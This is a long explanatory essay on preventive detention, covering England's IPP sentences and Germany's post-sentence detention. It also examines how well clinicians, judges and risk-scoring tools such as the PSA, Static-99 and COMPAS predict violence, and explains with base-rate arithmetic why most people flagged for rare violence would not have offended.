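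Uncertainty about release also harms prisoners. The Howard League's *Ending the detention of people on IPP sentences* (2025) reports that people serving IPP sentences harm themselves more often in prison than people serving other sentences. By March 2025, 94 of them had killed themselves in prison. A further 37 killed themselves after release in the five years to April 2024. Despair also complicates predictions of risk, because it can make a prisoner look unstable, and a board worried about risk may then keep him in prison.

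A basic sentencing mistake can go unnoticed through years of reviews. In April 2006, a judge gave Niki Dean Haycock an IPP sentence for offences that the IPP law did not cover. Rozenberg (2026), in *Flaw in the IPP system*, reports that the Court of Appeal freed him in August 2026. He had spent nearly 18 years longer in prison than he could have expected under a correct sentence.

In 2022 the House of Commons Justice Committee called the imprisonment for public protection (IPP) sentence "irredeemably flawed" and recommended that courts resentence everyone still serving it. UK Parliament's *Imprisonment for Public Protection (IPP) sentences are irredeemably flawed* also records the committee's view that nobody should receive a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the crime. Successive governments chose instead to shorten the time on licence. Under a 2024 Act, released prisoners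 qualified for a licence review after three years instead of ten, and the Sentencing Act 2026 reduced this to two, according to the Prison Reform Trust's *Sentencing and the use of custody*. These changes helped people who had already been released. For those still in prison, a University of Southampton submission to the committee listed other options, including limiting detention to the maximum fixed sentence for the offence and reversing the release test.

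In January 2026 a justice minister, Jake Richards, defended the government's refusal to abolish existing IPP sentences. He said in the Ministry of Justice's *Prison Sentences* (2026) that abolition would free people whom the Parole Board had found too dangerous, and put victims and the public at unacceptable risk. Seven months later the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to end IPP sentences before the next election. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026) says that work will begin immediately but that it "will take time to get this right".

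Richards was probably right that some of these prisoners would commit serious crimes, but so will some of the people the state releases at the end of fixed sentences. The Howard League's *Briefing on Sentencing Bill* (2025) compares IPP prisoners with offenders who committed similar crimes before April 2005 or were sentenced after December 2012. The date of sentencing did not make IPP prisoners forfeit more than those offenders did.

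IPP lacked the limits that most defenders of this view insist on. Morris would have released Doyle after six years at the latest, and Slobogin would have made the board justify keeping him after three. Walen could support longer detention, but a crime with a two-year tariff does not look serious enough to make someone permanently lose his protection against preventive detention. Still, Parliament left those limits out when it was frightened, and a prime minister has only now, fourteen years after abolition, promised to deal with the remaining sentences.

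Judges in England and Wales can now give some dangerous offenders an extended sentence, which combines a fixed prison term with a longer period on licence afterwards. At the end of June 2026, 9,697 prisoners were serving extended sentences, 7% more than a year earlier. The fixed term restores an upper limit, which is a large improvement.

### Germany's second track

German law separates penalties, which depend on guilt, from preventive measures, which depend on danger. One such measure is *Sicherungsverwahrung*, or preventive detention, which a court can order for a dangerous offender after he has served his sentence. This system is close to what Walen's theory would permit.

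In 1986 a court in Marburg convicted a man known as M. of attempted murder and robbery, sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered preventive detention afterwards. At the time, a first period of such detention could last no more than ten years, so he would have been free in 2001. In 1998 German legislators abolished the limit, even for people already in detention, and the courts kept him locked up. The Federal Constitutional Court approved his continued detention in 2004, reasoning that the constitution's ban on retroactive punishment did not apply because preventive detention was not a punishment.

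The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *M. v. Germany* (2009). M. was held in a separate wing of an ordinary prison, with a few privileges such as wearing his own clothes. The authorities offered detainees little therapy beyond what other long-term prisoners got. Criminal courts ordered the detention because of a crime, and it no longer had a maximum length. The European Court therefore concluded that the detention was a penalty and that Germany had increased it retroactively.

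They also found that the conviction no longer justified holding him. Under the law at the time, the Marburg court's order had authorised ten years of detention, and he was held longer only because the law changed in 1998. This finding limits the idea that a past crime permits later confinement. Even if M. lost some protection by committing his crime, the state could not decide twelve years after his conviction that he had lost more.

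The Constitutional Court changed course in May 2011 and declared the rules on preventive detention unconstitutional. It still held that the detention was not a punishment under German law, but said the state had to keep it clearly different from prison, with intensive therapy and a real prospect of release. It gave legislators two years to write new rules. Until then, courts could keep holding people like M. only if those people had a mental disorder and posed a high risk of committing the gravest violent or sexual crimes.

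Germany then built separate centres with more staff and better rooms. *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018) tested whether this was enough. In 1997, when he was nineteen, Daniel Ilnseher strangled a woman who was out jogging. He received ten years, the maximum under the law for young offenders. The trial court could not have ordered preventive detention, but a law passed in 2008, just before his sentence ended, made it possible. After the 2011 ruling, a court in Regensburg ordered it again because he had a sexual sadism disorder and was likely to kill for sexual gratification.

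The European Court's Grand Chamber upheld his detention from June 2013, when he moved to a new centre in Straubing. The majority accepted that the state was now holding him to treat his disorder, in a suitable institution, and that this changed the detention so much that it was no longer a penalty. The ban on retroactive penalties therefore did not apply.

The treatment and the conditions were improvements, and Leroy Hendricks would have benefited from them. But Ilnseher lost because he was ill as well as dangerous, so the case is a better precedent for confining people who cannot control themselves than for the forfeiture view. If Doyle had been sane and had finished his sentence, Germany could not have imposed the same detention on him retroactively under *Ilnseher*. A court would have had to order the detention when it convicted him, so that he at least knew his crime might lead to it.

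### Whether prevention is disguised as punishment

In *Punishing Dangerousness* (2001), Paul Robinson argues against disguised preventive detention. He points to American laws that impose very long sentences on repeat offenders, and to guidelines that add years for a criminal record. The extra years make sense mainly as prevention, because a man's earlier robberies may make another one more likely but do not make his latest robbery many times worse.

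Robinson thinks that disguising prevention as punishment damages both. People lose respect for criminal law when courts impose sentences that nobody could deserve. Prevention suffers because the judge must predict at trial how dangerous a man will be decades later, and many offenders grow less dangerous as they age. Robinson would therefore give Doyle the sentence he deserves and leave any further confinement to a separate system that reviews his case regularly.

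Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, replies in *Lifting the Cloak* (2011) that some preventive detention might be openly justified as punishment. Criminal law already punishes people for creating risks, as with attempts and many possession offences. If a person can be to blame for being dangerous, he might deserve punishment for that too. The usual limits on criminal liability would apply, so the state would have to prove his fault and keep the penalty in proportion to it.

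This argument works best for someone who could have made himself safer and chose not to. If Doyle knows he becomes violent when he drinks and turns down treatment that would probably help, he bears some blame for the risk. But the scoring tools also count things he is not to blame for, such as his age, and a young man doesn't deserve an extra year for being young. Punishing someone for being dangerous is also uncomfortably close to punishing Lawrence Robinson for being an addict, which the U.S. Supreme Court forbade.

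Husak's argument could therefore justify some additional punishment for Doyle, but probably much less than a sentence based on prediction would add. A state that wants to confine him for longer has to defend the extra time as prevention and accept the requirements that Germany's Constitutional Court imposed. Paul Robinson's charge is fair against IPP, which kept people in ordinary prisons long after their tariffs had run out. It is much weaker against Morris, because a sentence that the offender deserves anyway doesn't need to be disguised.

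## How well courts, clinicians and scoring tools predict violence

Judges and doctors hear about it when someone they released turns violent, but never find out which of the people they detained would have been harmless. This lopsided feedback probably makes them more cautious over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in courts, that the missing outcomes also distort the statistics. Judges notice things that aren't in the records, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse. If these do indicate how dangerous someone is, a researcher who assumes that detained people would have offended as often as released people with the same age and record will count too many detained people as harmless.

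Occasionally a court ruling or a legal deadline frees people whom officials wanted to keep, and researchers can then see what they do.

### People who got out anyway

A New York court sentenced Johnnie Baxstrom to at most three years for assault, and the prison later moved him to Dannemora, a hospital for mentally ill convicts. When his sentence ended in 1961, the state kept him there because its psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York had denied him equal protection, because other patients could get a jury trial and a proper review of whether they were dangerous.

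Hundreds of other patients were in the same position. Within months New York moved 967 people from its two hospitals for the criminally insane to 18 civil hospitals, whose staff were afraid of them. A year later, according to *Operation Baxstrom After One Year*, doctors had certified only seven as too dangerous for a civil hospital. Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* followed the patients for about four years, during which 26 of the 967 went back to a hospital for the criminally insane.

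Steadman also studied a sample of 246 patients more closely. About 20% had a recorded assault, in hospital or outside. Over an average of just over two years, police arrested 21 of the 121 patients who spent time in the community, and courts convicted nine of a crime of any kind.

The psychiatrists had been much too cautious about the group as a whole, but their judgement had some value. Steadman compared the patients they had held back with 359 others whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling. Of the approved patients, 6% had a recorded assault, and the patients held back were about three times as likely to have one. Age may explain part of the gap, because the approved patients were at least ten years older on average.

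The Baxstrom patients were middle-aged and had spent an average of fourteen continuous years in hospitals for the criminally insane, so their record is a poor guide to what a newly arrested thirty-year-old will do. Because half of them were still in civil hospitals in 1970, the transfers were a better test of whether they needed a secure hospital than of whether they could live safely outside hospital.

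In a 1996 study, Jeffrey Fagan and Martin Guggenheim looked at juveniles in New York whom judges had considered too dangerous to release before trial, but who went free because a federal court had ruled against the state's juvenile detention law. The judges had predicted fairly well which juveniles would commit some kind of crime, but poorly which would be violent. Fagan and Guggenheim concluded that detention would have prevented too little crime to justify the harm to the juveniles. However, the period before trial is a short time in which to observe violence, and judges might do better with adults, who have longer records.

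The closest evidence about men like Leroy Hendricks comes from California. The state could then commit a sexually violent predator for only two years before it had to prove its case again, and some men were released after little treatment. Jesus Padilla, a psychologist at Atascadero State Hospital, set out to learn what happened to them. Lave and Zimring, in *Assessing the Real Risk of Sexually Violent Predators*, reconstruct his findings from memos and court testimony.

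Padilla identified 121 of these men and found good records for 93. Two or more state evaluators had diagnosed each of them with a disorder that made him likely to commit another sexually violent offence. Their average score on the Static-99, a scoring tool for sex offenders, was six. According to the tool's manual, 36% of men with that score would be convicted of a new sexually violent offence within five years. The 93 men spent an average of 4.7 years in the community, and the police arrested six of them, or 6.5%, for a sex crime involving physical contact.

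Even if the police had arrested all 28 men Padilla could not trace, the rate would still have been only 28%, below the manual's forecast of 36%. Arrest records miss unreported crimes, but so do convictions, which the manual's figure refers to.

More seriously, the men who got out were not a random selection. Evaluators, judges and juries had let them go, perhaps because they saw signs of lower risk that the Static-99 does not measure. Lave and Zimring point out that the men who stayed had the same average age and score, but those men may have been more dangerous in other ways.

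Researchers in other states have traced men whom officials recommended or referred for commitment but never committed.

| State | Men followed | Length of follow-up | New sexual offence | How researchers counted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 93 | 4.7 years on average | 6.5% | Arrest |
| Minnesota | 161 | 4 years | 6.5% | Conviction |
| New Jersey | 102 | 6.5 years on average | 10.5% | Conviction |
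| Washington | 135 | 6 years | 23% | Felony conviction |

Lave and Zimring attribute Washington's higher figure to age. Most of the Washington men were under forty, while Padilla's were about fifty on average. In Washington, 39% of the men under thirty were convicted of a new sexual felony, but none of those aged fifty or over were. Age is a plausible explanation, and other studies also find that sexual reoffending falls with age. But Washington had only sixteen men in the oldest group, so even if their true rate had been 10%, the chance of seeing no convictions would have been almost one in five.

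Even in Washington, about three-quarters of the men had not been convicted of a new sexual felony after six years. None of these four groups fits the description Kansas used to justify its law, that such men were highly likely to offend again.

### Asking a psychiatrist

The Baxstrom patients' doctors used unaided clinical judgement. In this method, a clinician interviews the person, reads the file and forms an opinion from training and experience, without fixed rules about which factors to count.

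Psychiatric prediction of violence reached the U.S. Supreme Court in the case of Thomas Barefoot, whom a Texas jury had convicted of murdering a police officer. Under the sentencing law the Court had upheld in *Jurek*, the jurors had to decide whether he would be violent in future. Two psychiatrists, Holbrook and Grigson, testified that he would. Neither had examined him. They answered a hypothetical question about a man with his history, and a federal judge later noted that Grigson had expressed "extreme certainty". The jury sentenced Barefoot to death.

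In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness as evidence, even though the American Psychiatric Association had told the justices they were too unreliable. The majority thought that if ordinary jurors could predict dangerousness, it made little sense to exclude psychiatrists. They noted that the Association did not claim psychiatrists were always wrong about future danger, "only most of the time". They also cited the psychologist John Monahan, who had concluded from the best research then available that at most one in three clinical predictions of violence came true among people in institutions who had been violent before and had a diagnosis of mental illness.

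If violence is rare, a forecast that is right one time in three can still be better than guessing. But jurors who hear a doctor say he is certain will not think the odds are one in three. The majority in Barefoot v. Estelle answered that the defence could call its own experts and tell the jury about the research, though Barefoot's lawyers had called no expert at his trial.

The majority in *Barefoot* was probably too confident that challenging predictions in court would expose the weak ones. Steadman found that New York judges agreed with psychiatrists' recommendations on whether defendants were fit for trial in about 90% of cases, so in practice the psychiatrists were making the decisions. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls *Barefoot* the most heavily criticised criminal procedure decision in the Court's modern history.

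### Adding up points

Actuarial scoring replaces the clinician's opinion with a score calculated by fixed rules. Researchers take the records of people whose later behaviour they know, identify the factors associated with reoffending, and assign points to each. Anyone who applies the rules correctly to the same person should get the same total.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) shows how this works. Researchers built it with money from the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures, and judges in dozens of American jurisdictions use it soon after an arrest. It uses nine facts, the defendant's age and eight details of the criminal record and charges. As *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes, gender and race are not among them. The PSA produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no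 flag for the risk of a new violent crime. The flag uses these points:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| The current charge is violent | 2 |
| The current charge is violent and he is 20 or younger | 1 more |
| He already had another charge pending when arrested | 1 |
| He has any earlier conviction | 1 |
| He has one or two earlier convictions for violence | 1 |
| He has three or more earlier convictions for violence | 2 instead of 1 |

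The PSA flags defendants who score four or more points. A nineteen-year-old charged with assault while another case is pending gets two points for the charge, one for his age and one for the pending case, so the PSA flags him even if he has no convictions. A thirty-year-old in the same position gets only three points, so it does not flag him.

Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning the PSA's scores into a recommendation to the judge about release, so the recommendation for the same defendant can differ from place to place.

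The Static-99 works in a similar way. Its ten items include the number of earlier sexual offences, whether any victim was a stranger, and the sex of the victims. A revised version, the Static-99R, changes the points for age. The original manual gave a percentage for each total score, and the 36% for Padilla's men came from there. In 2009 the tool's developers began advising evaluators to report a category from low to high instead.

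COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use at several stages, is harder to inspect because its maker, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), publishes little about how it works. COMPAS produced the score in *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about using such scores at sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct the tool found something close to a simple weighted sum. Most tools now in use rely on older statistical methods, although people often describe COMPAS as artificial intelligence.

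Structured professional judgement is a compromise between clinical opinion and scoring by formula. The clinician works through a fixed list of risk factors, such as past violence, current symptoms and plans for release, and then decides whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. A well-known example is the HCR-20, which has twenty factors. The clinician can allow for something unusual, such as a stroke that has left a man unable to walk, but can also introduce errors, as when the state's expert in Andy Hyman's case raised her estimate because of an unreliable arousal test.

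### What an accuracy figure means

Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1.

The invented table of 100 defendants can show what a typical AUC means. Twenty people did serious harm and 80 did not, which makes 1,600 pairs of one harmful and one harmless person. The psychologist flagged only the harmful person in 896 pairs and only the harmless one in 96. She treated both people alike in the other 608, which count as half right and so add 304. Her AUC is therefore 896 plus 304, or 1,200, divided by 1,600, which is 0.75, even though 24 of the 40 people she flagged were harmless.

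Real tools rarely do better than she did. The best-known review, by Seena Fazel and colleagues (BMJ, 2012), covered nine tools and 68 studies from thirteen countries. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give its average AUCs as 0.66 for any crime, 0.72 for violent crime and 0.74 for sexual crime. Later reviews show no clear improvement. Sarah Desmarais and colleagues (2021) found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. Fazel and colleagues (2022) examined nine sentencing tools and found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

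These tools clearly do better than chance, but the AUC measures only how well they rank people. A tool could rank everyone perfectly and still give each person a risk five times too high. Researchers can catch that mistake by checking calibration, which is whether, for example, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk go on to offend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that very few studies report it. Padilla's results suggest that calibration matters a great deal, because the Static-99's percentages were far too high for the men in his study. A court deciding whether a man is "highly likely" to offend needs an accurate percentage as well as an accurate ranking.

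A tool's measured accuracy also depends on the outcome being predicted. Most studies count new arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crimes and depend partly on where the police look. A tool that predicts shoplifting well may be no use for predicting murder. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence is too weak to show which tool is the most reliable, or how well any of them would work somewhere new.

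### Judges compared with tools

Judges say they weigh many factors when they set bail. In an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton (2001), a simple rule using only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning model, a program that learns patterns from past cases. Cases went at random to strict and lenient judges, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' releases to estimate how defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They put too much weight on the current charge, often releasing high-risk people accused of minor crimes. In simulations, the model could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people,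 or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing misconduct.

This is the best evidence that a tool could beat judges, but the misconduct was mainly missing court, so it doesn't show that the model could pick out people who would seriously hurt someone. In a 2025 study of 62 judges, Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that some made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses hardly predicted misconduct.

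Machine learning is less widely used in criminal risk assessment than the publicity suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world example, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest that more complicated models offer little benefit when they have only a few facts to use, such as age and past convictions. A language model could read the whole file, including details that a scoring tool's fixed items don't cover, but researchers would have to test its forecasts, like those of other tools, against what people later did.

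### What judges do with a score

A more accurate forecast has no effect if the judge ignores it. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's sentencing tool for drug and property offenders and found that its influence faded over time. Judges often override the tool's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these departures varied with defendants' age, marital status and employment, usually towards leniency, while Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. A judge may override a score without misjudging the risk, for example if she knows that a young man is more likely to reoffend but thinks his youth makes him less to blame.

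Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the tool, they would have imprisoned fewer people, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. They had to assume that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, so their estimate has the same weakness as other comparisons of this kind.

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems. In a trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019, case numbers determined whether a judge saw the defendant's PSA. Judges who saw it followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. But *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which analyses the trial, found that seeing the PSA did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate. Following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did.

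A larger trial in Utah produced a different pattern. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases from four counties, where judges made the first release decision from paper files, without a hearing. The PSA's recommendations were more lenient than these judges' decisions. In 52.7% of the cases where judges did not see the PSA, they set cash bail when it would have recommended release without cash bail. Seeing the PSA seems to have made judges somewhat more lenient. They released 23.6% of defendants without cash bail when they saw it, and 18.3% when they did not.

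The tool's recommendations were therefore harsher than the judges' decisions in Wisconsin and more lenient in Utah, although it calculates scores the same way everywhere. The difference depends largely on the local rules for turning scores into recommendations and on how strict the judges already are.

The Utah figures also suggest that the judges' decisions and the PSA scores each contained information the other lacked. The table gives the share of defendants arrested or cited for a new crime within two years, in cases where the judge did not see the PSA.

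| | PSA would have recommended release without cash bail | PSA would not have |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released without cash bail | 9.8% | 17.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 14.0% | 23.1% |

Defendants with higher PSA risk ratings were arrested more often than others whom the judge treated the same way. Defendants for whom the judge set cash bail were also arrested more often than others with the same PSA rating, even though some of them spent part of the two years in jail. Combining the judge's assessment with the PSA should improve predictions, at least for crime in general, but the Wisconsin trial suggests that giving the judge a printout of the PSA results may not be enough to achieve this.

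### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Critics and defenders of preventive detention could agree on a fair test of these predictions. Before each decision, a clinician or tool would record the chance that the person will commit a serious violent crime within a fixed period. Researchers would then follow everyone who was released and compare the forecasts with what happened.

It is hard to learn whether the people judges normally detain would be violent if released. No judge would release the most dangerous by lottery, but in borderline cases, where officials are unsure, the state could decide at random whom to release and learn from the results. For more dangerous people, researchers would have to rely on differences between strict and lenient judges, and on court rulings that free a whole group at once.

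Trials of scoring tools would also need many judges, because the effect measured in one courthouse may depend on the judges who work there. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from the Wisconsin trial to simulate judges with different biases, and examines how those biases change the measured effect of the PSA.

Even if a 36% forecast of offending were accurate, courts would still have to decide whether that risk justified confinement. If only 6% of the men given that forecast went on to offend, a state could no longer cite it as proof that they were highly likely to do so.

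California was collecting evidence of this kind until 2007. Padilla had expected a reoffending rate of 37% or 38%, but the rate he found was much lower. After he testified about it in court, Jon De Morales, the new head of the state's commitment programme for sex offenders, accused him and his colleague of obtaining criminal records illegally. An investigation cleared them, but a month later De Morales, by then also the hospital's director, ended the study, and someone destroyed the paper records. Padilla and his colleague asked to restart the work, and in March 2008 De Morales replied that the hospital would not let volunteers do it. Lave and Zimring eventually obtained the electronic files, but these were too badly damaged for them to repeat the analysis. They suspect that officials stopped the research to protect the commitment programme, which then cost $147.3 million a year, though they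 admit that they don't know the real reason.

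## Why most people flagged for rare violence would not have committed it

Few people commit a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. In most American jurisdictions, 2% to 5% are arrested for a violent felony during that period, according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026). When the harm is this rare, a tool can rank people by risk fairly well and still be wrong about most of those it flags.

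Suppose judges release 1,000 defendants, 30 of whom (3%) would commit a violent felony. Pollanen's figures for COMPAS, from 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, show how a typical tool might classify this group. COMPAS flagged as high-risk 39.6% of the people later arrested for violence (its sensitivity) and 9.2% of the others (its false positive rate).

| | Would commit a violent felony | Would not | Total |
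|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 89 | 101 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 881 | 899 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

About 12% of the flagged people (12 in 101) would be violent, compared with 2% of the rest, so the flag carries some information. But most flagged people would not be violent, because harmless defendants outnumber violent ones by about 32 to 1. Flagging 9.2% of the harmless group therefore picks out far more people than flagging 39.6% of the violent group.

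The example assumes that COMPAS would sort people equally well where violence is rarer. In Broward County, the base rate was higher, at 17.3%, partly because the data used a broader definition of violence, and 47% of flags were correct.

### Odds before and after a flag

Bayes' rule gives the same answer and is easiest to use with odds. Before the assessment, the odds that a defendant would be violent are 30 to 970, or about 1 to 32. The tool flags 39.6% of the 30 and 9.2% of the 970, so a flag multiplies the odds by 39.6 ÷ 9.2, or 4.3. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio (LR), the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. A flagged defendant's odds are therefore 4.3 to 32, or about 1 to 7.5, which is a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%.

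In general:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × LR

If the base rate is p, the odds before the flag are p ÷ (1 − p). The odds after it are PPV ÷ (1 − PPV). Rearranging gives the LR that a tool needs to reach a chosen PPV:

LR needed = [PPV ÷ (1 − PPV)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p]

For a PPV of 50%, the first bracket equals 1, so at a 3% base rate the tool needs an LR of 97 ÷ 3, or about 32. For a PPV of 75%, the first bracket equals 3, so the tool needs an LR of 97. The rule uses only counts of people, so it applies equally to a psychiatrist's opinion, a neural network and a points score.

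Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl described this problem in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment* (1968), long before courts had bail algorithms. They imagined a population in which one person in 1,000 would kill, and a test that correctly classified 95% of those who would kill and 95% of those who would not. Among 100,000 people, the test would flag 95 of the 100 who would kill, along with 4,995 who would not. Its likelihood ratio would be 19, more than four times that of COMPAS, yet fewer than 2% of the people it flagged would kill anyone.

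They asked how a state could lock up "fifty-four harmless people" to stop one dangerous one if it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to suffer. (Their figures give about 53.) They also supposed that paranoid people killed five times as often as others. A state that confined all paranoid people would then hold 199 harmless people for each killer, and one that confined only those who failed the imaginary test would still hold about ten.

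### How far current tools fall short

Pollanen calculated the LR a tool would need at various base rates. Some of his results are:

| Base rate | LR needed for 25% PPV | LR needed for 50% PPV | LR needed for 75% PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

He estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6, a rough range because he inferred much of it from published AUCs. At the base rates he considers typical, the tools would need ratios of 19 to 49 for a flag to be right even half the time. He chose 50% as a familiar benchmark, which leaves open how high the positive predictive value should be.

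Data from Bernalillo County, New Mexico, suggest that the range is not too pessimistic. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) covers 22,387 felony cases in which the defendant spent time in the community before the case ended. The defendant faced a new violent charge in 4.8% of all cases, in 8.7% of those with the PSA's violence flag, and in 4.0% of those without it. These figures imply an LR of about 1.9, so the flag roughly doubled the odds of a new violent charge, but more than nine in ten flagged cases involved no such charge.

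OxMIV is a web calculator that estimates the risk of violent crime by people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* reports that it has a sensitivity of 62% and a false positive rate of 6%. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 10, well above Pollanen's range. Still, only 11% of the patients it flagged committed a violent crime, which implies that little more than 1% of all the patients did.

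The share of flagged people who are rearrested for violence also varies by place. In the data used to build the PSA, 7% of people with the highest risk score for violence were rearrested for a violent crime, according to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*. The figure was 3% in Kentucky and about 1% in Cook County, Illinois. Kentucky's courts had been using training materials that described flagged people as 17 times more likely to commit violence, which a spokesperson told The Appeal was a mistake. Even a correct multiple can mislead a judge who doesn't know the base rate, since three times a 1% risk is only 3%.

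### Why rescaling and a good AUC do not help

If a tool's percentages are too high, its developers can recalibrate them to match what people did. Pollanen proves that this leaves the LR at each cutoff unchanged as long as everyone stays in the same order. Suppose the tool in the first example showed judges a 36% risk for each of the 101 flagged people, and its developers corrected this to 12%. The same 101 people would be above the cutoff, and 89 of them would still be harmless.

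The correction would be worth making, because a judge who would jail someone at a predicted risk of 36% might release them at 12%. But it would not help her tell the 12 violent people from the 89 harmless ones. For that she would need new information about them or a model that made better use of the information she already had.

This problem does not show up in the AUC, because the AUC does not depend on the base rate. The psychologist in the earlier invented example had an AUC of 0.75, and 40% of the people she flagged were dangerous. Suppose she again flagged 80% of the dangerous people and 30% of the harmless ones, but only 30 of 1,000 defendants were dangerous. She would flag 24 of those 30 and 291 of the other 970. Her AUC would still be 0.75, but fewer than 8% of the people she flagged would be dangerous.

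*A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* reports on a five-question screening tool for patients leaving hospital. Its AUC for predicting violent convictions within a year was 0.67, close to the average for such tools, but only 1% of the patients it flagged were convicted of a violent offence in that time (its PPV). The tool was much more useful for identifying low-risk patients. Of the 2,359 who scored below the cutoff, only six were convicted of a violent offence within the year.

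The AUC does not measure how often the flag is right, so a judge who hears only the AUC could easily get the wrong impression. For example, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an organisation that supports courts using the PSA, describes an AUC of 0.65 for violence in one county as "good", which may be fair by the standards of the field.

### How many people a court must detain to prevent one crime

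Pollanen also expresses the result as the number needed to detain, which is 1 divided by the PPV. In the example of 1,000 defendants, this number is about 8.5, so a court that jailed everyone flagged would detain between eight and nine people for each one who would have committed violence.

He adapted the idea from medicine, where the number needed to treat is how many patients must take a drug for one to benefit. He says effective treatments have numbers from 3 to 100, so 8.5 would be respectable for a drug. But patients can usually refuse a drug, and few drugs do as much damage to the people they don't help as months in jail would.

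The calculation assumes that detention prevents the predicted offence entirely. If some detained people attack other prisoners or postpone their crimes until release, a court would have to detain more people than calculated to prevent one offence. If detention prevented only half the offences, the court would have to detain about 17. But the calculated number is too high if some of the violent people would each have committed several crimes.

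The number needed to detain also leaves out how long people spend in jail and whether a milder measure would have worked. Detaining nine people for a week is very different from detaining them for a year, but the number is the same. If an ankle tag would have prevented the crime, the court did not need to detain anyone.

### Predicting any arrest is easier

The difficulty is much smaller for common outcomes. Pollanen puts the base rate for any rearrest at 20% to 30%. At 25%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of only 3 to be right about half the people it flags, which current tools can achieve.

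In Bernalillo County, about 19% of all defendants faced a new charge of any kind, compared with about 30% of those with the top score for new crime. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, slightly worse than the violence flag's. But the top score was right more than three times as often as the violence flag, because new charges of any kind are more common. A 2012 review of many tools by Fazel and colleagues, summarised in the National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*, found a similar contrast. In that review, 52% of people rated moderate or high risk for any offence went on to offend, compared with 23% of those rated moderate or high risk for sexual offences.

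A tool looks more reliable when it predicts any rearrest rather than violence alone, but many of those arrests are a poor reason to jail anyone. Severson and Ferguson found that for 39% of the Bernalillo defendants with new charges, the most serious new charge was a misdemeanour or petty misdemeanour. Even among people with the top score, new charges for the more serious felonies were rare.

### Using a stricter cutoff

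Courts could flag fewer people by raising the cutoff score. This usually raises the likelihood ratio, because the people with the highest scores are the most likely to be dangerous, but the tool then misses most of the people who go on to commit violence.

An attempt to predict murder in Philadelphia shows how severe this problem can be. The city's probation and parole department wanted to know which of the people it supervised would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. About 1% were. Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, first fitted a standard statistical model to 30,000 cases and flagged anyone whose estimated risk was above 50%. The model flagged two people, one of them correctly, and missed 321 of the 322 people who were charged.

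They then tried a machine-learning method, set to weight a missed killer about ten times as heavily as a needless flag. When they tested it on 33,190 other cases, it flagged 2,340 people, 147 of whom were later charged with murder or attempted murder, and missed 198 others who were also charged. Its LR was about 6.4 and its PPV about 6%. The two models used different methods, but much of the difference in their results comes from the cutoff, because a model that flags 2,340 people will nearly always catch more killers than one that flags two.

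The method classified 93% of the cases correctly. But a model that flagged nobody would have been right almost 99% of the time, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees* points out.

The department could tolerate so many false positives because a flag led to closer supervision and extra services, not prison. If a false positive meant two years in prison, it would be hard to justify wrongly flagging 2,193 people to find 147.

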